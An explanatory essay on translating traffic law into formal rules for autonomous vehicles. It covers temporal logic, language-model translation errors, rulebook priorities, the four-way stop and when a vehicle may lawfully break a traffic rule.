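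That slip makes the rule too strict, but leaving out reaction time, which Rizaldi and Althoff did knowingly to keep the formula simple, makes it far too lenient. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, *u* − *v* is zero and any gap satisfies the rule, even one metre at 30 m/s, so the tailgater 10 metres behind an AV complies.

Other rules changed more in translation. The convention allows braking only for safety reasons and requires brake lights, but the braking formula checks only the lights. The convention also requires drivers to adapt their speed to the weather and visibility, but the speed formula checks only the posted limit. Rizaldi and Althoff acknowledge that "safety reasons" and visibility are hard to make concrete.

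The convention also requires road users to avoid harming other people or damaging the road. Under the formula for this rule, the space the AV occupies must never overlap with the space anyone else occupies. If a pickup hits the back of an AV stopped at a red light, the AV has violated the formula, though few lawyers would think it had violated the article. Rizaldi and Althoff hope that a car proved to satisfy all the rules couldn't be held liable for a collision. This definition makes the claim trivially true, because any car that has been in a collision has broken one of the rules.

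### Adding time and exceptions

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses a basic version to express traffic rules for German dual carriageways, and identifies gaps in how the regulations define their terms. The researchers refined their own definitions by testing them on recorded traffic. This exposes definitions that give silly results, but it could also shift the rules towards what drivers already do.

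A richer version, metric temporal logic, can express durations such as "within three seconds". Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used it for nine German motorway rules, drawing on court decisions and lawyers' advice as well as legislation. They first restate each rule in exact everyday language, so that a lawyer can check it before anyone turns it into symbols. Their rule on following distance is, slightly simplified,

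**G**( same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬**O**[0, 3 s](started cutting in) ⇒ safe distance kept ).

**G** means "at every moment", and **O**[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds". The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "implies". When another driver cuts in front of an AV, the AV therefore has three seconds to restore its gap. Article 13(5) contains no such exception, but without one the AV would be in breach immediately.

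The safe distance now includes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The AV can brake at 10 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 10.5, so when both travel at 30 m/s the required gap is

30²/(2 × 10) − 30²/(2 × 10.5) + 0.3 × 30 ≈ 11.1 metres,

or 0.37 seconds. As described earlier, Germany fines motorway drivers who follow less than 0.9 seconds behind, which at this speed is 27 metres. An AV could satisfy the formula and still get a fine. The logic is sound, but the numbers that someone put into it are more permissive than the police.

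The later work on junctions has a rule for stop signs:

**G**( crosses the line at a stop sign ⇒ **O**( **G**[0, 3 s]( line just ahead ∧ standing still ) ) ).

Whenever the car crosses the line, it must at some earlier time have stood still for three seconds with the line no more than a metre ahead. "Standing still" means moving at no more than 0.1 m/s. The researchers chose these values for their tests.

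The stop-sign rule depends only on past events, so a car can check it while driving. Rules on giving way are harder to check, because whether one car endangers another depends partly on whether the other car will reach the shared part of the junction within one second. This can be looked up in a recording, but a car on the road has to predict it.

### How often people break the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles recorded on motorways, each observed for several seconds. Of these, 62.92% always kept a safe distance, 77.92% always obeyed the speed limits, and 94.93% avoided unnecessary braking. Only 36.56% complied with every rule tested.

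The failure rates for the separate rules add up to 65.27%, and 63.44% of drivers failed at least one rule, so at most about 1.8% failed two or more. The drivers who sped and those who followed too closely were almost entirely different people. A rule-abiding AV would therefore stand out from most of the traffic.

At junctions, about 90% of recorded vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule. This figure overstates how well drivers obeyed stop signs, because most vehicles never passed one and so counted as compliant. If one vehicle in five had faced a stop sign, for example, a 10% failure rate would mean that half of those drivers failed to stop properly. Maierhofer and colleagues found that the offenders mostly rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it.

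American data show a similar pattern. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined safety distances and speed limits in recordings released by Waymo and found that people often depart from both. It concludes that AVs need information about how people drive as well as about the rules.

### Rules in controlled English

Few lawyers can read temporal logic. One alternative is to write the rules in restricted English that a computer can process. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues proposed a structured natural language for rules of the road. It uses fixed sentence forms, so people can still read a rule after an engineer has made it precise.

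Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) use a similar language, Logical English, in *Mind the Gaps*. Software translates it into Prolog, a programming language whose programs are lists of facts and if-then rules. They began with rules 170 to 183 of Britain's Highway Code, which deal with junctions. Where the code uses MUST, a statute makes breaking the rule an offence. Most of the other rules describe good driving, with phrases such as "take extra care" that a machine can't apply without further rules.

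The system separates detecting a breach from judging it. A simulated roadside monitor records a *potential* violation from observable facts, such as a moving vehicle and a red light. A second program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle had permission. It classifies crossing on red as mitigated for an ambulance and punishable for an ordinary car. This resembles how courts treat excuses, and it means that the monitor doesn't need a rule for every exception. However, the monitor's rule is crude because, taken literally, it also catches a car that is braking normally as it approaches a red light.

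These projects cover very different amounts of law, and only some have met real traffic.

| Work | Law covered | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and Althoff | Five Vienna Convention rules for motorways, one exemption | No real drives reported |
| Esterle and colleagues | German dual carriageways, without right of way | Recorded traffic |
| Maierhofer and colleagues (motorways) | Nine German rules | Over 2,500 recorded vehicles |
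| Maierhofer and colleagues (junctions) | Five German rules, without pedestrians, cyclists or police signals | Over 2,000 recorded and simulated road users |
| Sartor and colleagues | Highway Code rules on junctions | Simulation with three roads and two junctions |

### Language models as translators

Translating a whole traffic code by hand would take years, and the law would change in the meantime, so researchers have tried using large language models. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system called TR2MTL, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to translate German and Vienna Convention rules into metric temporal logic.

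Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, measured how often such translations are wrong. They took 20 rules from German court decisions about one road marking, the solid white line, and had GPT-4.1 translate them into Prolog in three ways. People then checked whether each program ran and meant the same as the original rule.

| Method | Wrong translations |
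|---|---|
| Plain English, with 19 worked examples | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Simplified Logical English, with 19 worked examples | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Four guided steps, no examples | 5 of 20 (25%) |

In the guided method, the model first identifies who must do what and when, then describes the road scene in ordinary words, and finally writes the code. It got three more rules right than the plain English method, which is at most weak evidence that it works better, and it got one rule wrong that both simpler methods got right. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4.1. But even with a much lower error rate, an AV would have several incorrectly encoded laws in a traffic code of several hundred provisions, and someone would have to check every provision to find them.

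Some of the mistakes were small but serious. In a rule about a lane marked for going straight ahead *or* turning left, the plain-English method produced "and" instead of "or". Experts make this kind of mistake too. The convention's rule about keeping to the rightmost lane exempts emergency vehicles and cars that are overtaking. As printed, Rizaldi and Althoff's formula applies to any car that is "not a priority vehicle *or* not overtaking". That includes all ordinary cars, so the formula would ban them from overtaking.

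Language models can also select the rules that apply to a particular scene. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions under which it applies, using a scheme of 227 labels. They then trained a small model to do the labelling. It found 95.3% of the correct labels, and 76.3% of the labels it chose were correct. Without this training, the same model found slightly more of the correct labels, but only 19.3% of the labels it chose were correct.

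Wrong labels matter because the system retrieves a provision only if the scene has *all* of its labels. The untrained model often added "intersection" to provisions that only mentioned traffic lights. The system would silently omit such a provision at a light in the middle of a block.

The retrieved provisions then became instructions about what the car must and must not do. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the wording scored 0.733 against human-written answers for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions. The untrained model on its own scored 0.234 and 0.152. These scores measure shared words, not error rates, so an instruction that omitted only the word "not" would score well.

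Jian and colleagues also used their system to monitor 20 AVs from research institutions on real roads with simulated traffic. Of these, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way to someone with priority. The 15 test scenes were designed to provoke violations, so the figures don't measure how often such cars break the law on ordinary journeys.

### What the wording leaves out

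Vague words are the most obvious obstacle. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that legislators keep rules loose partly so that courts can decide cases on poor evidence. A translator can replace a vague phrase with a number, as Maierhofer and colleagues did when they turned "only slightly higher speed" into less than 5.55 m/s (12 mph). This makes the rule checkable but adds a limit that legislators didn't vote for. Alternatively, the translator can keep the vague phrase as an undefined term, as GPT-4.1 often did with phrases such as "safe distance". One rule in the German set allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", and the assessors accepted two of its three translations. Even with a faithful translation of that rule, a car couldn't determine whether a fallen branch counts as an exceptional case.

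Unwritten exceptions cause a different problem, because the formula looks complete without them. The formula for the German motorway rule against unnecessary braking accounts only for other vehicles, so under it a car that brakes hard for a deer on an otherwise empty road has broken the law. A lawyer would at once add an exception for deer, and then perhaps for a mattress, smoke or a child on the hard shoulder, but such a list is never complete. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules*, also count informal rules and cultural expectations among the "rules of the road", and these appear in no statute.

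Rules also vary by place and date, since cities set different speed limits and amendments take effect on particular days. The same sign can imply a different order of priority in different countries. In the German formulas, drivers who face stop signs have equal priority, so each must give way to traffic from the right. At an American four-way stop, the driver who stopped first normally goes first, and the right-hand rule applies only when drivers stop at the same time. A car that followed the German rule there would wait for a driver on its right who had stopped later and expected it to go.

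Some rules depend on other people's compliance. One of the German court rules allows a pedestrian crossing a road with a solid white line to trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. All three methods mistranslated it. The rule concerns what the pedestrian may assume, and Prolog rules about permitted actions offer no obvious way to express that. An AV that relies on such an assumption also needs criteria for when to drop it.

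### The four-way stop

Matt Richtel and Conor Dougherty reported in The New York Times (*Google's Driverless Cars Run Into Problem*, 2015) that a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009. It was waiting for the human drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward, looking for an advantage.

The following rule would produce this behaviour:

**G**( AV enters ⇒ AV has stopped ∧ it is the AV's turn ∧ every other waiting car is standing still ).

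It looks sensible because the law requires the other drivers to stop, and a stationary car is clearly not about to drive into the AV. If everybody obeys the law, each driver stops, the condition is met and the AV goes.

Suppose that at every moment at least one driver is creeping. The condition is then never true, so the AV is never allowed to enter. It breaks no rule by waiting, because the formula only restricts entering. If a second requirement were added, **F**(AV enters), where **F** means "at some future moment", no driving policy could satisfy both, since the other drivers control whether the condition ever holds. Even if the drivers do pause, the AV may wait a long time. If each of three drivers stands still 30% of the time, independently of the others, all three stand still at once only 2.7% of the time.

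#### Counting a slow car as stopped

The simplest fix is to loosen the definition of "standing still". Suppose the AV treats anyone moving at up to 0.5 m/s as stopped, and the two paths cross 6 metres beyond the other driver's line. If that driver suddenly accelerates at 2 m/s², he reaches the crossing point in 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 from a true standstill, so the AV loses very little safety by ignoring the difference. This tolerance doesn't help with drivers who roll through at 2 m/s, though, and raising it that far would make the word "stopped" meaningless.

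#### Asking whether the others can stop

A better fix replaces "is standing still" with "can still stop before our paths cross". Under the RSS limits used earlier, a car moving at 0.5 m/s needs about 0.8 metres to stop, and one moving at 2 m/s needs about 2.4 metres. Both can stop within 6 metres, so the AV may take its turn, but it must brake if a driver keeps coming.

The AV can still get stuck if one driver after another goes before it does, because it has to let each of them clear the junction. Always giving way also encourages these drivers, as it does tailgaters.

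#### Edging forward

The AV can show that it intends to go by moving forward slowly after a full stop. Erico Guizzo's *How Google's Self-Driving Car Works* (IEEE Spectrum, 2011) reports that Google's car advanced a little at a four-way stop if other drivers didn't let it go. At 0.5 m/s, an AV that takes half a second to respond can stop in about 0.3 metres, so it can still yield if another driver goes.

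Edging forward works because it changes what people do, and no formula about the AV alone can guarantee that change. Where a pedestrian crossing lies just beyond the stop line, the AV must keep off the crossing whenever anyone might use it, so at a busy crossing it may have no room to edge forward.

#### A time limit

A rule that let the AV go after ten seconds would be dangerous, since another car might be entering the intersection in the tenth second. The time limit should cancel only the duty to wait for another driver's turn, and the AV should still have to check that others can stop. The limit would then let the AV proceed when the driver who arrived first sits waving or looking at a phone, a case that edging forward may not solve.

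Identical time limits fail when four identical AVs arrive together. Each waits for the car on its right until the time limit expires, and then all four set off at once. Random delays would help. If two AVs each choose a random delay between zero and four seconds, they will start within half a second of each other about 23% of the time. If that happens, both can stop and choose again. The chance of three clashes in a row is about 1.3%.

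Even with all these repairs, nobody can prove that the AV will get through the junction, because an endless stream of drivers might approach too fast to stop. One can prove only that the AV will enter if usable gaps keep appearing. This assumption is reasonable for most junctions, and a specification should state it explicitly.

#### Whether the repaired rule is still the law

The first two repairs bring the rule closer to the law. Under traffic law, each driver must stop and give way where required, but a driver who has stopped doesn't generally have to wait until everyone else has obeyed too. The literal rule made other people's compliance a condition of the AV's permission to move. Removing that condition leaves all of the AV's duties intact.

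Edging is probably lawful too, if the AV has first made a proper stop and it isn't somebody else's turn. It satisfies the German stop-sign formula, which restricts crossing the line only until the car has stood still behind it for three seconds. Under Rule 171 of the Highway Code, which Sartor and colleagues translated, drivers MUST stop behind the line and are then told to wait for a safe gap. A car that edges out to *create* a gap only loosely follows that second instruction, particularly if it makes a driver with priority brake.

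The time limit goes furthest beyond the text. A court would probably accept that a driver who sits still for ten seconds has given up his turn, but an engineer chose the ten-second figure. Regulators could openly write such a number into law, as they do with speed limits.

Rolling through the stop as human drivers do would get the AV moving fastest and fit in with the traffic, but it is the only fix that clearly breaks the law. To allow it, an engineer would have to claim that keeping traffic moving can outweigh the duty to stop, and even an accurate translation of the traffic code contains no such ranking.

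## Ranking the rules when they conflict

Traffic law settles some conflicts between its rules. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model that US states adapt for their own traffic laws, forbids drivers to stop in a junction except "to avoid conflict with other traffic", as D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues point out in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Many other conflicts have no such clause. Outside business and residential districts, Nevada requires drivers to signal for at least 300 feet before a turn, but forbids them to travel more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. If moving into the lane and turning out of it count as separate manoeuvres, nobody can obey both rules. Human drivers rarely notice, but a planner that treated both rules as absolute would never turn left from such a lane.

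### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for conflicts between driving rules. The method uses a *rulebook*, which is a set of rules arranged by priority, each with a measure of how badly the vehicle violates it.

The measure of violation is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a number *r(x)*, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone nearby as well as the AV's own. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues prefer to count the seconds spent above the limit, or to multiply those seconds by the largest excess. If the measure simply gave 1 to any drive that exceeded the limit, a car that had to speed briefly would have no reason to slow down again. When the seconds are multiplied by the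 largest excess, four seconds with a peak of 55 km/h score 40, and ten seconds with a peak of 47 km/h score 20. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a crash still has a reason to brake.

For any two rules, the author of a rulebook can rank one above the other, give them equal rank, or leave them unordered. The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of outcomes:

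*x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

The AV may break a rule more badly only if doing so lets it do better on a more important one. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable, and the AV may choose either. Censi and colleagues prove that the ranking never runs in a circle. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, none of the three would be best.

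### A delivery truck in the lane

This example simplifies one of theirs, with invented numbers. A delivery truck has stopped at the kerb and takes up 1.2 metres of a lane 3.5 metres wide, leaving 2.3 metres clear. A double line separates the lane from the oncoming lane, which is empty. The AV is 1.9 metres wide and should leave a metre between itself and the truck. It can stay in its lane and pass 40 centimetres from the truck, go 60 centimetres over the line to leave the full metre, or wait five minutes for the truck driver to come back.

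| Manoeuvre | Delay | Distance over the line | Missing clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 300 s | 0 m | 0 m |
| Squeeze past | 0 s | 0 m | 0.6 m |
| Cross the line | 0 s | 0.6 m | 0 m |

Each manoeuvre breaks exactly one of the three rules, so the choice depends entirely on the priorities.

| Priorities, highest first | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Progress, clearance, lane | Cross, squeeze, wait |
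| Progress, lane, clearance | Squeeze, cross, wait |
| Progress, then clearance and lane unordered | Cross or squeeze (incomparable), then wait |
| Clearance, progress, lane | Cross, wait, squeeze |
| Lane, clearance, progress | Wait, squeeze, cross |

Swapping the lane and clearance rules in the first row changes the best manoeuvre from crossing the lane boundary to passing closely within the lane. Censi and colleagues saw the same change when they ran a planner for nuTonomy's research car with both rankings. The path crossed the boundary to give a stationary vehicle more room when clearance ranked first, but stayed in the lane and passed closer when lane keeping did.

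Leaving two rules unordered can be useful. A regulator might decide that AVs shouldn't wait for ever behind trucks but let each manufacturer choose how they get past. Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer who adds a missing priority, or adds a new rule below all the others, never reverses a preference the regulator has already set. But two companies' cars may then behave differently behind the same truck, and an oncoming driver can't know which behaviour to expect.

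A real rulebook would also rank a rule against collisions above the three in the example, so that the AV would not cross the line in front of an oncoming car. In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They regard only the top rank of human safety as settled, and think regulators should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate.

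### The trouble with strict priority

Putting safety first causes little trouble when judging finished drives. Most involve no collision, so they tie at zero on the collision rule, and the lower rules determine which is better. But an AV has to choose before the outcome is known, using only estimates of risk. Two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the lower rules would almost never affect the choice.

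Suppose the AV behind the truck estimates its chance of a collision at 1 in 100 million if it waits, 1 in 10 million if it crosses the line, and 1 in a million if it squeezes past. If any reduction in collision risk outranks all progress, the AV must wait however long the truck stays. It should also never have left the depot, because almost any journey is riskier than staying parked. The rules about lanes, comfort and arriving on time would never affect what the car does.

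#### Thresholds

One repair is to let the AV ignore risks that are small enough. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, scores a planned path on each rule by

max(*ρ* − *γ*, 0),

where *ρ* is the estimated risk of violating the rule and *γ* is the greatest acceptable risk. If *γ* is 1 in 5 million for collisions, waiting and crossing both score zero, and squeezing past scores 8 in 10 million. The progress rule then decides between the two acceptable manoeuvres, and the AV crosses the line.

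The drawback is that differences in risk below the threshold have no effect on the decision. In the example, the AV accepts ten times the risk of waiting, and would do so even to save one second. Small risks also add up. A car that made a thousand decisions a day, each at the limit of 1 in 5 million, would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of a collision that day, so a fleet of 5,000 such cars would have about one collision a day.

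Ignoring small *differences* in risk can make the AV's preferences circular. Suppose the AV ignores any difference of up to 1 in a million. Path A has a risk of 3 in a million and no delay, path B has 2 in a million and ten seconds' delay, and path C has 1 in a million and twenty seconds' delay. The AV prefers A to B and B to C because each is faster and nearly as safe. But it prefers C to A because the difference in risk, 2 in a million, is too large to ignore. Wongpiromsarn proves that her fixed threshold never produces circular preferences.

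The designer must also choose how to measure risk. A manoeuvre might do no harm 96 times in 100 and cause 10 units of harm the other four times. Its average harm is then 0.4 and its worst case is 10. Its *value at risk* at the 95% level, the smallest amount of harm that is not exceeded in at least 95% of cases, is zero. Its *conditional value at risk*, here the average harm in the worst 5% of cases, is 8. Wongpiromsarn's proofs hold for any of these measures, so a company could use value at risk and report zero risk for a manoeuvre that hurts someone once in 25 attempts.

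#### Weights

The designer can instead give each rule a weight and add them together, which lets the AV move while still taking small risks into account. Suppose one collision counts as much as a million minutes of delay. Crossing the line raises the risk of a collision by 9 in 100 million compared with waiting, which counts as much as 0.09 minutes of delay, so the AV will cross whenever this saves more than about five seconds.

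But weights let enough inconvenience outweigh any risk. If the AV is holding up a bus carrying 60 people and counts everyone's delay, it will accept 60 times as much risk to save a minute as it would if it were delaying one person. Unlike strict priority, weights also require someone to state how many minutes of delay are worth a collision.

Weights can also produce compromises that nobody wants. On any path between squeezing past the truck and crossing the line fully, each extra centimetre of clearance puts the AV a centimetre further over the line. If the designer adds the squares of the two violations with equal weight, the path with the lowest total goes 30 centimetres over the line, which breaks the law, and still passes too close to the truck, at 70 centimetres.

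#### Groups

Sorting 200 rules into a dozen groups cuts the number of pairs to rank from 19,900 to 66. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenes with rulebooks for judging how AVs drive in them, groups its rules by purpose, such as direct safety, road compliance, precaution, making the car's intentions clear to others, and passenger comfort. The order of the groups can depend on the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress can rank above road compliance, so the ambulance may drive against traffic.

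Grouping rules saves work but leaves both earlier difficulties in place. Rules in the same group can't be compared without weights, and the groups are still in strict order. If the order changes with the situation, the AV also has to recognise the situation correctly. If it mistakes an ordinary delay for an emergency, it will apply the wrong priorities.

### From rulebook to planner

A rulebook can rank any two paths, but an AV has to find a good one among infinitely many within a fraction of a second. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If there is none, the planner tries relaxing one set of rule groups at a time, in a fixed order, until it finds a path. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks paths by which rules they satisfy. Three rules give eight ranks, from satisfying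 all of them to satisfying none. The number of ranks doubles with each added rule, and the rank alone doesn't distinguish a car 1 mph over the limit from one 40 mph over.

A more traditional method minimises violations of the highest-ranked rule, then of the next without making the first worse, and so on. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) instead combines the ranked rules into a single adjustable score and improves the path step by step. In a test on 150 scenes from recorded Waymo drives, with five rules and the same number of computing steps for each method, the two tied in 117 scenes. Both usually satisfied every rule, so the way a method handles conflicts mattered in at most 33 scenes. In one of those, a vehicle cut in and braked to join a traffic jam. The new method moved into the free lane and passed, while the older one stayed behind. The other vehicles only replayed their recorded drives,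 so the test couldn't show how a real driver would have reacted to the pass.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps the strict order and states the rules in a logic that can be used to measure how far a drive is from satisfying them. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) aims to plan fast enough for a moving car. It uses "slacks", amounts by which the planner may exceed a limit, arranged in tiers that favour the more important rules. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) accounts for risk when choosing steering and braking commands, and treats weighted sums and strict orders as special cases of one framework. These methods help an AV follow a ranking faster and more exactly, but somebody still has to choose the ranking, including whether the double line should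 outrank the delay.

### Whether an AV may break the law

The simplest answer is that it may not. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a planner that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and removes every manoeuvre that would violate them. In a no-passing zone, it removes lane changes for overtaking. Behind the truck, an AV with this filter could only squeeze past or wait. If a child ran out and the only clear space was across the line, the filter would also have removed the option of swerving there.

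D'Amato and colleagues, a group from Ford and Stanford University, want AVs to obey explicit traffic rules except in emergencies. Their AV first keeps its duty of care to every road user, then avoids harm, and then follows the traffic code. It may set aside a traffic rule only if

1. it must do so to avoid or lessen an imminent collision,
2. it has no lawful way to avoid the collision,
3. it predicts that obeying would cause greater harm, and
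4. it does not breach its duty of care to anyone else.

The planner must also choose a path that it predicts will end with the vehicle obeying the rules again or in a safe state. The path typically extends about ten seconds ahead. Without this requirement, the planner might avoid one collision by driving into a situation beyond the range of its predictions.

The conditions come from the legal defence of *necessity*, which excuses someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. Florida's version requires, among other things, a real and imminent danger that the defendant didn't intentionally create. D'Amato and colleagues say that an AV should still avoid hurting people when its own mistake created the danger, even if its maker then loses the defence. Some courts have gone further and found no offence at all. The court in *Leming v. Texas* held that a driver may prudently leave the lane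 to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

Necessity doesn't apply to the delivery truck case because nobody is about to be hurt, so the answer depends on the wording of the local law. If the law lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would allow the AV to count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and cross when reasonably safe. If the ban has no exception, they would require the AV to stay on its own side. They accept that obeying the law will sometimes slow AVs down, and say that a company that thinks a rule is pointless should take it up with regulators.

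The best argument for making AVs obey the traffic code is that it keeps the public in control of how they drive. A legislature that lowers a speed limit immediately changes how AVs drive, but the public loses that control if every company decides which laws matter. A human driver who breaks a rule makes one decision on one occasion, while a company that programs the same exception makes it for every car it runs. Waymo's more assertive driving shows that companies already face such choices.

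The case against strict obedience is that lawmakers wrote traffic codes for people and expected police and courts to use judgement, so a machine that applies the words literally may enforce a rule more harshly than anyone intended. Nevada requires AVs to comply with its traffic laws, while Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving recognises that human drivers sometimes need to break a rule, and that it may be hard to give a machine the judgement to do so.

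Even narrow exceptions depend on the AV recognising an emergency. If an AV needs to cross on red at one in a million stops at red lights, but its software wrongly predicts a collision at one in 100,000, it will cross without reason about ten times for every time it has one. The requirement not to endanger anyone else makes most of these errors harmless, but only if the software that wrongly predicted the collision perceives the junction correctly.

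It is also unclear how well the necessity defence fits a company. The defence developed around people who faced a sudden choice, whereas an engineer may have programmed the violation years earlier. The extra time could count in the company's favour, since it had time to plan carefully, or against it, since it had time to find a lawful alternative.

#### Speeding with the traffic

Wongpiromsarn describes a highway where the limit is 65 mph and most people drive at 80, and notes that driving at either speed may increase the risk of an accident. If vehicles in the AV's lane are two seconds apart and the AV keeps to 65, a driver catches up with it about every 11 seconds and has to brake or change lanes. At 80 mph, the AV would force fewer drivers to do this. But it would carry about 50% more kinetic energy into a crash, and would need 80 metres to stop instead of 53 if it braked at 8 m/s².

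D'Amato and colleagues would keep the AV at 65, because no collision is imminent. Co-author Chris Gerdes said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that some people in the industry favour "naturalistic driving", in which the car speeds if humans do, but that this has no legal basis.

If collision risk strictly outranks the speed limit, the AV must speed whenever it estimates that this is even slightly safer, so this seemingly cautious ranking gives it broad permission to break the law. If the rulebook instead sets a threshold for acceptable risk, the AV must obey the limit as long as driving at 65 is safe enough. It can usually make this safe enough by keeping to the slow lane and leaving a long gap ahead. The case for speeding also weakens as AVs become more common, since many cars travelling at 65 would slow the traffic around them.

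If an aggressive pickup driver were about to hit the AV from behind, D'Amato and colleagues would let the AV exceed the speed limit, provided it had no lawful way to avoid the collision and endangered nobody ahead. It would have to slow down again once the danger had passed.

#### Crossing a red light to escape

Suppose the AV is waiting at a red light and the pickup comes up behind it too fast to stop. The AV should first move into any space before the stop line, because that breaks no rule. If this isn't enough and the AV can see that the junction is empty, the four conditions allow it to cross. They forbid it to cross if a pedestrian is on the crossing or a car with a green light is close. They also forbid it if a building hides the side road, because D'Amato and colleagues think a court could consider a move into a hidden area negligent.

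Timing is the main difficulty, because a stationary AV often has to move while the driver behind could still brake. If the AV waits until a collision is certain, it will probably be too late to escape, but if it moves earlier, the collision may not count as imminent. A specification would need to state how probable a collision must be before the AV may move, and neither the traffic code nor the necessity defence does so.

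Sometimes the AV can't avoid a collision but could make it milder by moving forward. The first condition covers lessening a collision as well as avoiding one. Elsewhere, though, D'Amato and colleagues treat all collisions as equally harmful, regardless of severity. Censi and colleagues' measure of kinetic energy handles this better, since the AV scores lower for a milder impact.

### What experts said about a cyclist and a double line

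Most conflicts on the road are less dramatic. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of the 35 AV experts they contacted for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, and they were based in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel.

The researchers first asked what an AV should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including obeying the law, reducing risk, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. They then showed a video of an AV behind a cyclist riding at half the AV's speed, on a road with a double yellow line. The passenger had an important meeting. The opposite lane was empty, but no safe place to pass was in sight.

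Experts who predicted the AV would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several thought it *should* overtake, for a wider range of reasons: staying behind might hold up traffic, frustrate passengers and make the cyclist nervous. Only one expert, a specialist in AV law, said explicitly that it should stay behind. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts treated safety as non-negotiable and obedience to the law as conditional.

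These answers don't show that experts favour breaking the law. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks and asked what would happen rather than what should happen, so only some participants volunteered a view on what the AV should do. Some expected a human to take the wheel and overtake, which a robotaxi passenger can't do. Participants also had different laws in mind, and one pointed out that British drivers may cross the line to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

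The experts' agreement about safety didn't settle what the AV should do, because they used safety to argue for both choices. One thought overtaking was risky, while another, a safety consultant, thought disrupting the traffic was. The consultant also thought AVs should match the speed of traffic when rigidly obeying the limit would be more dangerous. One expert warned that an AV that had to avoid all risk might not move at all. People can therefore agree that safety should rank first in a rulebook and still disagree about what to measure as safety.

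Arithmetic could settle some of the disagreement about the cyclist. Suppose the AV travels at 30 mph and the cyclist at 15, and the AV has to gain 25 metres on the cyclist to pull out, pass and return. This takes 3.7 seconds, in which the AV covers 50 metres and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 50. The AV therefore needs to see at least 100 metres of clear road, plus a margin. If the opposite lane is clear only as far as the next bend, that may not be enough.

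People on the same road may also want different things. In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) give the example of a pedestrian approaching a crossing. The passengers may want the AV to stop only if a collision is imminent, while the pedestrian expects it to slow down early. Salem and colleagues want developers to record which expectation each rule serves and the assumptions behind it, so that somebody can later find the assumptions that turn out to be unsafe.

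### When a collision is unavoidable

The "trolley problem" is the question of whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. For AVs, the question becomes whom a car should hit if it must hit someone. D'Amato and colleagues answer that the AV should brake and steer as hard as it can to avoid the person in its path, but must not bring anyone else into the crash. If a pedestrian steps out, the AV may cross a double line to miss them when the opposite lane is empty, but if a car is coming the other way, it must stay in its lane and brake, even if it will still hit the pedestrian.

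They contrast this with the view, which they attribute to Noah Goodall, that the AV should minimise overall harm. They object that no AV can predict the results of a collision several seconds ahead. They also cite Patrick Lin's warning that a car which minimised harm might aim for cyclists with helmets because they are more likely to survive. Gerdes adds that people who follow the rules should have nothing to fear from an AV.

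The objection about prediction is strong when the possible harms are similar, but much weaker when one is far more severe. If the AV can either hit a pedestrian at 40 mph or scrape the side of an oncoming car, it doesn't need an exact forecast to tell which is worse. The duty-of-care answer still forbids the scrape. It also makes whoever created the danger bear it, which seems harsh if that person is a four-year-old.

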